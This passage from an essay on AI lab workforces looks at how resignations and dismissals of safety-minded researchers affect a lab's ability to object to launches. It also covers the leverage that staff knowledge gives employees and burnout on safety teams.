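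What employees know also gives them power, even when their labour is not scarce. Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views within two days, and a company cannot prevent that by automating his job. But a lab with 20 researchers has only 20 potential witnesses, and can choose them carefully. Staff who want lasting protections, such as access for outside evaluators or a safety team's right to halt a release, therefore have good reason to press for them while companies still need many people.

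### Whether the most cautious people leave

Hirschman warned that those who care most about quality may be the first to leave, and that seems to apply here. The seven people who left in September and October (Coxon, Benton, Engels, Robinson and the three whom OpenAI dismissed) were all outspoken about risk, and six of them worked on safety. Although they were a tiny share of the labs' combined workforce, losing them matters more than their number suggests.

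Suppose a safety team has 50 members, of whom 20 would be willing to oppose a launch. If five of the 20 leave, the team shrinks by 10% but loses a quarter of its likely objectors. If the company fills the five posts with people like the original team, two of the recruits will be willing to object, bringing the total to 17. The total may be lower if applicants have read about the dismissals and the boldest apply elsewhere.

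Some departures also strengthen the people who remain. Hubinger and Marks spoke up because Coxon resigned, and both kept their jobs. Engels and Benton can now criticise the labs from METR without risking their shares. Whether a company becomes less cautious depends on whether it listens to outside critics and how freely its staff can talk to them. A resignation followed by open debate, as at Anthropic in September, is less harmful than a dismissal that leaves colleagues afraid to talk.

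Exhaustion may also drive cautious people out. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote in July that safety teams "have to sprint to prevent new risks to society every few months". Capabilities teams largely set that pace, because each new model brings new dangers to test for. The Financial Times has also reported on stress at the UK government's AI Security Institute, where staff have to keep up with the labs' releases and earn far less than lab employees.

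No study has measured burnout among safety staff or compared it with burnout among capabilities staff, who also work long hours. If burnout is common among safety staff, better pay and stronger whistleblower protection would do little to keep safety teams intact. Those teams would need more people or more time between models.
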